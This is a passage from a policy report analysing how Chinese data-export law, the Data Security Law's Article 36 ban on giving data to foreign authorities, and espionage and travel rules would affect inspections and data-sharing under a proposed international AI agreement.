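The AI part of the list does not mention compute logs. Other parts class data on the operation and traffic of critical information infrastructure in certain industries as important, and a regulator might by analogy treat compute logs the same way if the data centre counted as critical infrastructure. The part on trade and logistics covers records closer to those in the proposed chip register. It includes customs records of leading companies in fields such as AI and chipmaking, if the business holding them handles at least a quarter of such a company's import and export records, or more than 1,000 declarations, in a year. A freight agent that had cleared most of a developer's imported processors would need an assessment before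 showing those records to a foreign inspectorate.

Beijing's list applies to organisations registered in the city's designated zones. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, and the list does not classify their test data as important. The Cyberspace Administration's 2025 answers allow other zones to adopt an existing list for the same field, so the entry could spread. The list was designed to ease exports, but it publicly classifies as important the kinds of data that national catalogues do not seem to mention. Until other zones adopt the entry, some Beijing developers may therefore be worse off than their rivals elsewhere.

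The Beijing Municipal Government's 2024 edition of the list classed AI data covered by the technology export controls as important data. The current edition instead leaves such data to the export control and foreign trade laws. If the Ministry of Commerce adopts its draft catalogue, the ministry's licensing rules would therefore apply first to a restricted model's weights.

### Viewing data from abroad

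Data can count as exported even if they never leave a Chinese server. Securiti's *China's New Measures for Security Assessment of Data Exports* notes that the official filing guidelines treat data stored in China as exported if people can retrieve or download them. The Chinese text specifies access by foreign organisations and individuals, and counts merely consulting the data.

This affects any agreement that relies on remote access. Scher and colleagues propose letting the treaty body's staff examine training code through a secure link. If those staff were in Geneva, viewing the code would be an export, and so would receiving a live feed of a data centre's power use. If the Cyberspace Administration regarded the code or the feed as important data, the operator would need an assessment before switching on the link.

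It is less clear whether the export rules apply when a foreign inspector reads a screen inside China. No data crosses the border at that moment, but the guidelines' wording about foreign organisations could be read to include the inspector's employer. Any notes or photographs the inspector later took home would be an ordinary export of data.

### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese developer wants a foreign laboratory to repeat its safety tests. It plans to send a report of its results, a sample of user conversations containing sensitive personal information about 12,000 people, and a description of the model's training data. The developer does not operate critical infrastructure, none of the material is a state secret, and it has exported no other personal information this year. The laboratory is private; if it were a foreign regulator, the developer might need further approval under the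 ban on giving data to foreign authorities.

| Item | Under the national rules | Under Beijing's negative list | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test report | No procedure, unless an authority has identified the contents as important data | Possibly a security assessment | Whether "test data" includes results |
| Conversations with sensitive data on 12,000 people | Security assessment | Possibly a standard contract or certification | Whether the sample is training data, and whether the laboratory's work is product testing |
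| Description of training data | Probably no procedure | Probably no procedure, if it is general | How much detail turns a description into valuable research data |

Under the national rules, the conversations most clearly need an assessment, because 12,000 is above the limit of 10,000. Beijing's list is more lenient for text used in model training, algorithm development or product testing. It requires an assessment only when the sensitive information covers 100,000 people or more, and a standard contract or certification is enough from 10,000 up to that number. But the higher limit applies only to training data. The sample would need an assessment in Beijing too if the developer had never trained on these conversations, or if officials did not accept a foreign safety check as product testing.

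If the developer cut the sample to 9,000 people, it could use the standard contract or certification anywhere in China, but only because it has sent nothing else. If it had exported sensitive information on 3,000 other people in February, the total would again be 12,000. MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026) reports that a company in this position must file for an assessment, which will also cover the data it has already sent under a contract or certification.

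Removing names would probably not be enough. Chinese law treats information as personal until nobody can identify the individual or restore what was removed, and a long conversation about an illness or a dispute at work may identify someone without a name. If the developer relies on its users' consent, it also needs their separate consent to the export, which would be slow to collect from 12,000 people. The laboratory could avoid most of this by testing the model with invented conversations. *Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, recommends synthetic data to foreign health companies facing the same rules.

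The report and the description carry less personal risk but more legal uncertainty. A one-page table of grades is unlikely to concern a regulator, but a full set of prompts and answers showing how the model can be made to help with a cyberattack might meet the definition of important data even if no catalogue lists it. Similarly, stating that 40 per cent of the training text was Chinese web pages is harmless, but a complete account of how the developer selected and mixed its sources is close to a trade secret that bears on competitiveness. The developer could send the simpler documents at once and file for an assessment of the rest. If the package included the training dataset itself, the developer would almost certainly need an assessment because of the number of people mentioned in the data.

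### Approvals, refusals and penalties

The Cyberspace Administration's April 2025 answers seem to contain the latest totals it has published. By March 2025 it had completed 298 security assessments, of which 44 involved important data. It refused seven of those 44, or 15.9 per cent. The 44 applications covered 509 items of important data, and it approved 325 of them, or 63.9 per cent. A company whose application succeeded could still be refused permission to send some of the data it had listed.

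The regulator approved more than 90 per cent of data exports overall in 2024 and blocked the others as unnecessary or insecure, according to Chik, in *China approved more than 90 per cent of overseas data transfers*. These figures give some reason to think that an AI developer could get approval, but they don't separate AI from other industries, and companies that expected a refusal may never have applied. Most applicants were also pursuing ordinary business, so the figures don't show how the regulator would treat a request to send data to an arms-control body.

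Under the Data Security Law, a company that unlawfully exports important data faces a fine of RMB 100,000 to 1 million, or RMB 1 million to 10 million (up to about $1.4 million) in serious cases. Regulators can also suspend its business, revoke its licences, and fine the managers and staff responsible up to RMB 1 million each. Breaking the rules on core data in a way that harms China's sovereignty, security or development interests brings a fine of RMB 2 million to 10 million, and prosecution if the act is a crime. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches.

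The amended Cybersecurity Law raised its top fines to match the Data Security Law's, at RMB 10 million for a company and RMB 1 million for an individual, according to Cory (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, which advises the US Congress. It also extended the law to any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. Regulators penalised the fashion company Dior in September 2025 for sending personal information to its French parent without approval, and China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) describes a fine on the travel company Ctrip for unlawful data exports. A fine of RMB 10 million is small for a large AI company, but the threat to its licences and to individual staff is more serious.

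A *national security review* is separate from the security assessment of exports. Article 24 of the Data Security Law allows the state to review any handling of data that affects or may affect national security, and makes the decision final. Under the related cybersecurity review measures, critical infrastructure operators must file for review before buying certain network products, and companies with data on more than a million users must do so before listing abroad. The review office can also open a case itself. Cory points to the 2023 review of the American chipmaker Micron, in which officials cited risks to critical infrastructure but never published the facts behind them. The state could use the same power to examine an AI company's dealings with an inspectorate, even if each transfer had followed the correct export route.

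### How much discretion the state keeps

Cory argues that the system imposes detailed duties on companies while leaving the state almost unconstrained. The Cyberspace Administration is an organ of the Communist Party as well as a state regulator, and no independent court reviews how the state obtains data. He thinks the definition of important data is so loose that officials can designate commercial data as important after the fact. He also cites the researchers Sacks, Chen Zeng and Webster, who found a contradiction in Article 2 of the 2024 provisions. Companies must identify and declare their own important data, yet they need not file for an assessment unless an authority has notified them or published the category. Cautious companies will therefore declare data that bolder ones leave undeclared until an authority tells them it is important.

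Cory advises businesses and was arguing for a tougher American trade policy, but his criticism of the definition does not depend on that. Thibaut sees a real opening in routine health research, but calls uncertainty a "defining feature" of the regime and expects regulators to keep treating important data both flexibly and conservatively.

The Chinese government says its controls are narrow and have become narrower. In its April 2025 answers, the Cyberspace Administration stressed that general data can move freely and that important data can leave once an assessment finds no danger to national security or the public interest. The 2024 provisions raised the assessment threshold for non-sensitive personal information from 100,000 people to 1 million and added the exemptions for contracts, staff and emergencies. Chinese experts quoted in Cao's *New data rules boost digital economy* (2024) welcomed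 the provisions as a positive signal to business. According to an anniversary statement in GMT8 Press' *Implementation of the "Regulations on Promoting and Standardizing the Cross-border Flow* (2026), the provisions have cut companies' compliance costs.

The reform eased exports for retailers and airlines, but it did much less for the material that an AI agreement would require. The threshold for sensitive personal information is still 10,000 people, though the reform shortened the counting period, which used to begin on 1 January of the previous year. The reform also ended the rule that a company handling personal information on 1 million or more people needed an assessment to export any of it, so a developer with millions of users can now send a small sample of conversations under a standard contract or certification. Exporting important data still requires an assessment, whatever the amount.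 Outside the free trade zones, the reform's main concession for important data was a promise that companies need not file until an authority has identified the data as important.

That promise could help a Chinese government that wanted to comply with an agreement. As long as no authority had identified a developer's compute totals as important data, the developer could send them abroad without an assessment or a change in the law. But a treaty partner could not rely on this, because a ministry could notify the developer at any time that the next set of totals was important data.

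## The ban on giving data to foreign authorities without approval

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bans organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. Lawyers call such a rule a *blocking statute*. Unlike the export rules, which depend on the type of data, it applies to all data, however harmless. A developer could therefore need approval to tell such a body how much compute it had used, even though the export rules would probably let that figure leave China freely. It is unclear from the text whether an AI inspectorate would count as a judicial or law enforcement body.

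### What Article 36 covers

In the NPC Standing Committee text, the second of Article 36's two sentences contains the ban. The first requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign judicial and law enforcement requests for data under Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

The ban applies even if nobody has asked for the data. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, point out that both earlier drafts covered only data that a foreign body had requested, and the final text dropped this condition. If hackers stole a Chinese developer's weights, the developer would need approval before sending its server logs to the FBI. Zhou and colleagues also read "law enforcement" widely enough to include the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator. That fits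 Chinese usage, in which the term (执法) covers both the police and regulators that inspect and fine companies.

The ban applies to data stored within China, wherever they came from. On Zhou and colleagues' reading, it covers test results produced in Singapore but saved on a server in Hangzhou, but probably not records that a company collects in China and stores only abroad. They advise that a company that first sends a copy to a foreign head office would still need approval before the copy went to a foreign authority. The Chinese word for "within China" also appears in the Cybersecurity Law, where CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that it normally excludes Hong Kong and Macao. Gibson Dunn (2021), an American law firm, adds that the law containing the ban does not define "stored" or specify whether the ban extends to work that merely reflects stored data. A model report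 would be work of that kind, since it summarises a developer's records.

Article 36 would apply even if an inspector from a foreign law enforcement body only read a screen inside a Chinese data centre, because it does not require the data to cross a border.

The article does not name the authority that gives approval, or set criteria or a deadline. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* (2021) infers from the article's reference to reciprocity that officials will consider how the other country has treated Chinese requests. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require a government to clarify a concern within five days, and a developer helping its government do this could not be sure of a decision on approval in time.

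Under Article 48, a company that breaks the ban receives a warning and may also be fined RMB 100,000 to 1 million. If the consequences are "serious", a term the law does not define, the fine is between RMB 1 million and RMB 5 million (about $700,000), and regulators may suspend the business or revoke its licences. The managers and staff responsible can be fined up to RMB 500,000 each.

### Three related bans

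Three other laws contain similar bans, which differ mainly in what they protect and from whom.

| Provision | What it protects | Recipient | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in China | Foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | The "competent authorities", unnamed |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal information stored in China | Foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | The "competent authorities", unnamed |
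| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, Article 4 | Evidence and other help with criminal cases | Foreign countries | Competent authorities, including the courts, prosecutors and police |
| Securities Law, Article 177 | Documents on securities business | Anyone abroad | The securities regulator and other relevant departments |

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law adds little to Article 36 except much higher fines. The 2018 judicial assistance law would affect an AI agreement mainly through incident alerts. For example, if Chinese officials warned Washington of an attack and American prosecutors then asked a Chinese cloud company for evidence against the attackers, the request would have to follow that law's procedures. The law sets no penalty for breaking its Article 4, but Zhou and colleagues report that some companies still sought permission, formally or informally,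 before giving material to foreign authorities.

Article 177 of the Securities Law, which figured in the dispute over US inspections of Chinese companies' auditors, also bars foreign securities regulators from investigating directly in China. Article 36 contains no such ban. It restricts what people in China may hand over, while other laws govern whether foreign officials may enter a site.

### The Nuctech case

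The best-documented test of Article 36 abroad concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the European Commission searched its Polish and Dutch subsidiaries under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission investigate whether support from non-EU governments distorts competition. The inspectors asked for 21 employee mailboxes, all archived on servers in China, according to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), a note by VBB, the law firm representing Nuctech.

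The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand. They argued that obeying it would break Article 36, its counterpart for personal information (Article 41), the Data Security Law's rule on exporting important data, and the State Secrets Law's ban on sending secrets abroad without approval. The court's president refused in August 2024. The order, *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), noted that disclosure would break these provisions only if it took place without Chinese approval, and that the companies had not shown that they had asked for approval or that any mailbox contained state secrets. The president added that companies that choose to do business in the EU cannot, in principle, use another country's law to avoid EU rules.

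This ruling denied interim relief and did not decide whether the demand was lawful. The EU's highest court upheld it in March 2025, and the main case was still pending in June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* infers that Nuctech might have resisted the demand if it had sought Chinese approval and been refused.

EU penalties also gave Nuctech a strong reason to comply. The Commission can fine a company that obstructs an inspection up to 1 per cent of its yearly turnover and add daily penalties (Wolters Kluwer, *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*). For a large company, this could far exceed the RMB 5 million maximum under Article 48. In April 2026, Nuctech told the court that EU officials had made it hand over digital information "under duress" (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information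 in FSR raid*).

American courts take a similar approach. In the 1987 *Aérospatiale* case, the US Supreme Court held that a French blocking statute did not remove an American court's power to order a French company to produce documents.

China responded to the EU with a stronger instrument, Decree 835, which the State Council issued in April 2026. Its opening articles appear in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The decree lets the Ministry of Justice declare a foreign state's measure to be improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. The ministry must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or those of its citizens and companies. After such a declaration, nobody may carry out the measure or help with it.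 A Chinese company with a special need to comply can apply to the ministry for an exemption.

The ministry first used this power on 15 May 2026, against the EU's investigation of Nuctech. Its spokesperson accused the EU of demanding "broad and unnecessary information located within China" (translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026)). On 19 August it made a second declaration, about an EU investigation of the retailer JD.com. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026) points out that the August declaration did not specify which requests were excessive, and that no public precedent shows how the ministry would handle exemption applications. Foreign organisations that take part in a measure the ministry has condemned risk having their assets in China frozen and losing access to Chinese data.

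The declarations change a Chinese company's position more than a foreign court's. Before them, a company could ask for approval under Article 36 without any sign that the government objected. Now the government has publicly forbidden cooperation with two investigations. Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, expects the Commission to ignore the ban and perhaps to treat a refusal as evidence against the company. According to Geopolitechs, the Commission did something similar around 2010, when Chinese banks withheld loan records in an investigation of coated paper. It substituted higher interest rates from elsewhere and concluded that the paper makers had received subsidies. A partner in an AI agreement might draw a similar inference from missing compute logs, but an error could then bring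 down the agreement rather than raise a tariff.

### Is an AI inspectorate a law enforcement body?

An international organisation has the strongest argument for falling outside Article 36. The Chinese text refers to bodies of a foreign country (外国), whereas the Securities Law and the State Secrets Law use a wider term that covers anything outside the mainland (境外). An organisation that China had joined would not be the body of a foreign country in the ordinary sense. It would also not be enforcing law against the companies it visited if its inspectors could only record facts and report them to the members.

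The Ministry of Justice cited articles of Decree 835 against the EU, although they also refer to a "foreign state" and the EU is not one. This weakens the argument that the ban's wording excludes an international body. But the Commission was enforcing EU law, which China never accepted, and could fine the companies. An inspectorate acting under a treaty that China had signed would be quite different. The greater difficulty is that, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty body would pass everything to the US government, so Chinese officials could argue that a company reporting to the body was indirectly supplying American agencies. That argument would be much harder to sustain if the treaty barred governments from using the material in prosecutions or export control cases.

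A foreign government's AI safety institute is harder to classify. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models but cannot fine or prosecute developers, so neither is literally a law enforcement body. However, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the term could cover any part of the US executive branch, which would include the American centre. The centre also belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls on exporting advanced chips to China. If a Chinese company sent the centre a list of processors with their serial numbers, the department's investigators could use it to enforce those controls. The company would be wise to obtain approval first. It would also be wise to do so before dealing with an inspection team that another government sends to investigate a suspected violation, since such an investigation is much more like enforcement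 than a safety test is.

Article 36 should not apply to a private evaluator that a developer hires to test its model, because the evaluator is not a public authority. It is unclear whether it applies if the evaluator works for a foreign government or must report its findings to one. Jones Day leaves open whether the ban covers data that a company gives to a private opponent under a foreign court's order, and there is similar doubt about a report that reaches a foreign government through an evaluator. New State Council rules on supply chain security add a further risk. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, reads them as prohibiting people from collecting information only where doing so breaks another Chinese law, but expects more official scrutiny of anyone gathering data in China to meet foreign legal requirements. An evaluator checking where a developer got its chips might attract that scrutiny.

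If a recipient falls outside Article 36, the company does not need this approval, but the export rules and the State Secrets Law still apply. Whether Article 36 applies matters most for harmless data. A company could probably send a compute total or a one-page table of test grades to a recipient outside the article without any procedure, but it needs approval to send even the table to a law enforcement body. Important data would need a security assessment whoever received them, and would seem to need the approval as well if the recipient were a law enforcement body.

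A developer that reports to China's own national authority avoids the problem, because the recipient is Chinese. The national authority would then have to decide whether it could pass the report on. Article 36 would therefore obstruct an agreement most where companies deal directly with foreign inspectors.

### What the treaty clauses do

Article 36 mentions treaties only in its first sentence, which governs how the Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data. The ban in the second sentence has no exception for a company answering a request that a treaty permits. If China joined an AI agreement, the authorities would have a legal basis for approving disclosures, and probably a duty under international law to do so. But a developer that sent data straight to a foreign enforcement body because the agreement required it could still be breaking Article 36.

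Joining the agreement would arguably count as approval. Article 36 does not expressly require officials to approve each disclosure separately, so the competent authority could presumably approve a class of disclosures in advance, such as compute declarations in an agreed format. But a company would want that approval in writing, because it could not tell from the treaty's ratification alone whether a particular request fell within the agreed terms.

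Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law is more permissive. It allows companies themselves to export personal information under a treaty's conditions, and it is the statutory basis for the article in the 2024 network data regulations that lets them do so. It does not cover weights, compute logs or other data that do not identify anyone. It also does not clearly override Article 41 of the same law, so a company that meets the treaty's conditions might still need approval to send conversations to a foreign law enforcement body.

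The Data Security Law has no matching clause for other kinds of data. Its Article 25 mentions international obligations, but as a reason to restrict exports of controlled data, not to permit them.

Article 4 of Decree 835 also allows China and another state that claim jurisdiction over the same conduct to settle the matter by treaty, diplomacy or talks between their agencies. The Ministry of Justice would have little ground for condemning an inspection that China had agreed to, because such an inspection would be hard to describe as a violation of international law. But the ministry could object to a request that went beyond the agreed terms. For example, if an inspector who had come to count chips asked who had sold them, the ministry could declare the question improper, and the data centre's staff could not then lawfully answer without an exemption.

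## Espionage law and the people inspectors would need to question

Breaking the Data Security Law's ban on giving data to foreign authorities mostly exposes companies to fines, whereas individuals can be detained under the Counter-Espionage Law. This matters for an AI agreement because inspectors learn a good deal by questioning people. An engineer may be able to explain in two minutes a gap in a data centre's logs that outsiders would need weeks to analyse, but only if the engineer can answer without risking detention.

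### What has counted as espionage since 2023

Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) defines espionage. Most of the definition covers conventional spying, such as joining a foreign spy agency, pointing out targets to an enemy or hacking state networks. But even when no spy agency is involved, its third paragraph applies to any foreign organisation or individual that steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully provides protected information, and to any Chinese person or company that colludes with one.

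Before its 2023 revision, the Counter-Espionage Law's provision on obtaining and sharing information protected only state secrets and intelligence. The legislature added "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". Pillsbury, an American law firm, points out that such information now has the same protection as state secrets. It does not have to be classified. The State Secrets Law provides for classification levels, secrecy periods and markings, from which an employee can tell what is protected. The Counter-Espionage Law has nothing similar for this wider category and does not define "related to".

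The 2023 change affected the criminal law less than many foreign commentators feared. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law already punished anyone who supplied state secrets or "intelligence" to foreigners, usually with five to ten years in prison, or life in the worst cases. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters that bear on national security and interests and are not yet public or should not be made public. Long before 2023, therefore, a person could go to prison for giving foreigners unclassified information.

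The revision made more difference to cases too minor to prosecute, which the state security organs (the Ministry of State Security and its local offices) punish themselves. Under Article 54 they can detain an individual for up to 15 days and fine them up to RMB 50,000 (about $7,000), or more if the person profited. For an organisation, the usual maximum fine is RMB 500,000, and the state security organs can also advise regulators to suspend its business or revoke its licences.

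A register of AI chips or the test results of a frontier model would be hard to present as unrelated to China's security or interests. An honest participant in an inspection would therefore have to rely on the word "unlawfully" (非法), which qualifies "provide" in the Chinese text. A disclosure is not unlawful if Chinese law permits it and the company has followed the approved procedure. It is less clear whether a participant could lawfully answer an inspector's unapproved follow-up question, and an official might describe persistent questions of that kind as "spying out" information (刺探).

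### What state security officers may do

Some of the law's powers apply even to people who aren't under suspicion. With approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above, officers on a counter-espionage assignment may examine electronic devices and software, and may read and take documents and data. If they find a danger to national security on a device, they must first order the owner to remove the danger, and may seize the device if it remains. A company that refuses to give them data faces penalties under the Data Security Law.

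Officers investigating espionage may also search people and premises, look into suspects' finances and freeze property. They may summon a person who has violated the law and question them for up to eight hours, or 24 in complex cases. Everyone concerned must give truthful evidence. According to the National People's Congress text, a person who knows of someone else's espionage crime and withholds evidence can be detained for ten days and fined RMB 30,000.

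The time limits on questioning do not apply in criminal cases. Under the Criminal Procedure Law, investigators can hold a suspect in a national security case for up to six months at a place they designate, before any formal arrest. The suspect needs the investigators' permission to see a lawyer.

Officials can restrict travel across the border largely on the basis of what a person might do. The ministry can temporarily stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person "may" harm national security once abroad, and can refuse entry to a foreigner who "may" endanger it. Provincial state security organs can stop anyone they suspect of espionage, including a foreigner, from leaving. The ministry can also expel a foreigner who violates the law, and a deported person may not return for ten years. Its decision to expel someone is final, although people can challenge most other penalties through an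 administrative review and then in court.

These powers could also expose American secrets. An inspector might arrive in China with notes from a visit to a Texas data centre the month before, and unless special protections applied, Chinese officers could lawfully copy them. The law requires officers to keep trade secrets confidential and to use what they find only for counter-espionage work, but that would probably do little to reassure an American company.

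### Who would have immunity

The Counter-Espionage Law has no exception for treaty inspectors, so the agreement would have to protect them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China has joined, gives its inspectors much of the protection that diplomats have. The host state may not arrest or prosecute them, or search their papers and approved equipment. Chinese law can accommodate this, because Article 11 of the Criminal Law requires offences by people with diplomatic immunity to be resolved through diplomatic channels.

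| Person | Immunity | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited inspector | Yes, if the agreement grants it | Refusal of entry, or expulsion |
| Private evaluator hired by the inspectorate | Only if the agreement gives the evaluator an official status | Without that status, search, detention and prosecution |
| Chinese engineer who answers questions | No | Punishment for any answer that goes beyond what officials approved |
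| Chinese whistleblower | No | Prosecution for unlawfully supplying information to foreigners |

China could still refuse entry to an inspector who has immunity. The Counter-Espionage Law includes a power to refuse entry, and border rules that the State Council (2026) issued in July provide for refusing foreigners on China's countermeasures and "unreliable entity" lists. An inspector could be on one of these lists because of earlier work for an American defence contractor. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by letting a state object to named inspectors in advance, which is much less disruptive than turning one back at the airport when a 24-hour deadline is running.

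An inspectorate might hire a private evaluator for work its own staff could not do, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. The 1946 convention on the privileges and immunities of the United Nations, which China joined in 1979, shields "experts on missions" for the UN from arrest and from legal action over what they say and do in their work, and makes their papers inviolable. If the inspectorate were outside the UN, the AI agreement would need a similar clause to protect the evaluator. Without one, the evaluator would be an ordinary foreign consultant paid by a foreign organisation to collect information about a strategic industry. Even with one, the evaluator's Chinese interpreter and research assistants might have no protection unless the agreement also covered local staff.

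A Chinese engineer would need the employer's consent to answer inspectors' questions about trade secrets. Rules that took effect on 1 June 2026 expressly list algorithms, data and computer code as possible trade secrets and allow fines of up to RMB 5 million, according to Euronews' *New trade secret rules* (2026). Since 2021 it has also been a crime to supply trade secrets unlawfully to foreigners, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. The employer can remove that risk by agreeing to the disclosure, but it cannot consent on the state's behalf to releasing information that bears on national security.

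The engineer would need clearance from the government for that, preferably in writing and broad enough to cover follow-up questions. If a Chinese official supervised the interview, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, that official could later testify that the engineer had kept to the approved subjects, so supervision might protect the engineer. But the engineer would be very unlikely to admit to a violation with the official present. State security officers could also ask the engineer afterwards what the inspectors had wanted to know, and the engineer would have to tell them.

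Whistleblowers have the least protection. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among the ways to check an AI agreement, because an employee may know about a secret training run that no sensor has detected. But a Chinese employee who told an inspectorate about such a run would be doing so without approval, and therefore unlawfully. A colleague who knowingly helped could face the same penalties. The Counter-Espionage Law protects and rewards informants only if they help state security. Citizens must promptly report any espionage they discover, so a co-worker could be obliged to report the whistleblower.

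An agreement could require China to protect employees who report violations to its national authority, which would then have to notify the inspectorate. This might work if a company had broken the rules without the government's knowledge, but employees would be unwise to use it if the government had ordered the violation. The inspectorate could still try to hide its sources, for example by interviewing many employees at a site so that nobody could tell which of them had given it a lead. However, it could not protect a source once state security had identified them.

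### The cases behind foreign fears

Much of foreign companies' fear of the revised law comes from three cases in 2023. All three began before the law took effect on 1 July that year, so the authorities didn't need its wider definition of espionage to pursue them.

On 20 March 2023 officials raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm. They detained all five Chinese employees there and closed the office. China's foreign ministry said the firm was suspected of unlawful business operations. That summer Beijing's statistics bureau imposed a penalty of about RMB 10.7 million ($1.5 million) on Mintz for carrying out 37 "foreign-related" investigations without a permit. The company announced in March 2025 that all five employees were free. The authorities never publicly explained the detentions, which lasted up to two years, and no espionage charge became public.

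Capvision, a consultancy with offices in Shanghai and New York, arranges paid conversations between its clients and industry experts. In May 2023 Chinese state television showed police and state security officers searching several of its offices in China. The broadcaster accused the company of neglecting its duty to prevent espionage and of taking work from foreign clients with close links to governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies. It also reported that an expert surnamed Han, a senior researcher at a state-owned company, had received six years in prison for supplying state secrets and intelligence to foreigners. The authorities did not name the foreign clients or publish the information Han had given them, and they do not seem to have announced a criminal charge against Capvision itself.

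In the third case, Chinese officers detained a Japanese executive at the drugmaker Astellas in Beijing in March 2023, shortly before he was due to return to Japan. They formally arrested him that October, and prosecutors charged him with espionage in August 2024. After a closed trial, a Beijing court sentenced him on 16 July 2025 to three and a half years in prison. Japanese media reported that the court found he had given information to Japanese intelligence for payment. China has not published the judgment or described the information, so outsiders can't tell whether he was a spy or had discussed matters that a businessman in another country could discuss freely.

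Only the Astellas case produced a known espionage conviction of a foreigner, but the Mintz and Han cases are probably closer precedents for an AI agreement. The people detained at Mintz were local staff, and an evaluator would also need local staff. Han went to prison after answering a foreign client's questions for money, although he may have known that the answers were secret.

Chinese officials reply that the law targets espionage, not normal business. The foreign ministry said in 2023 that every country has a right to protect its security through legislation, and that companies that obey the law have nothing to worry about. A year after the revision took effect, *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision* (Liu, 2024) gave the official case for it in Global Times. The article quoted observers who called the revision an urgent necessity, and it credited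 the security agencies with stopping several foreign operations, including one by the British intelligence service MI6.

China does face foreign espionage, and known cases are few compared with the number of foreigners who do business there. But the law does not define normal business, and because trials are secret, companies cannot work out where normal business ends and espionage begins. A treaty could set that boundary for inspections by listing the questions inspectors may ask and having the Chinese authorities confirm in advance that answering them is lawful.

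### Travel limits on AI staff

Chinese AI researchers may also need to travel abroad under an agreement to work for the treaty body, attend technical meetings or explain an incident to foreign counterparts. Article 45 of the State Secrets Law requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad. Officials may refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Under Article 46, the restrictions continue for a period after these people leave their jobs.

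These articles apply to an engineer at a private AI company only if the engineer does secret work, but in practice the limits seem to reach further. On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. A Reuters summary of that report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), gives two reasons: the travellers might disclose confidential information about China's progress, or the United States might detain executives and use them as a bargaining chip. GZERO Media (2025) describes the instructions as warnings from officials in technology centres such as Beijing and Shanghai rather than a formal ban.

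In March 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding key research staff's passports so they could not leave the country without approval (summarized by NDTV). The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government had ordered this.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad. A longer version of the Bloomberg story, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), says that officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just for their seniority or employer. Previously, some engineers had to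 report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. Neither company commented, and the number of people affected is unknown.

Bloomberg reported in late September that the requirement to get approval for travel abroad had spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of that report, the sources stressed that this was not a blanket ban but expected the list of people to grow. Families that need permission for short trips are less able to leave for good, which would matter a great deal to a potential whistleblower.

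The State Council's border rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026, contain two new grounds for an exit ban that could affect AI staff. If a citizen's unlawful activity abroad endangered national security and interests, officials may bar them from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. Officials may also bar someone who has violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, and the rules set no maximum period for this ban. The deciding authority must normally give written reasons, but it need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

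吳 treats the new rules as the legal basis for the wider travel limits. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at Han Kun, read them more narrowly. They say that the technology ground requires an actual violation, that officials may not bar someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer, and that the rules create no general system of exit approval. Judging by the text, they appear to be right, so a requirement to seek permission before every trip would need another basis. That could be the State Secrets Law, for those who do secret work, or the ministry's power under the Counter-Espionage Law to stop people from leaving if they may cause harm abroad. It could also be informal pressure, which few Chinese companies would resist.

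Even on the lawyers' narrower reading, the rules create a risk for an engineer who meets treaty officials in Geneva. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation abroad could count as transferring controlled technology, and single out AI researchers as needing particular care. HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, objects that under the ground for activity abroad, embassies and provincial governments judge what a person did in another country. The immigration administration's answer is that the rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel and won't restrict normal activities (Global Times, 2026).

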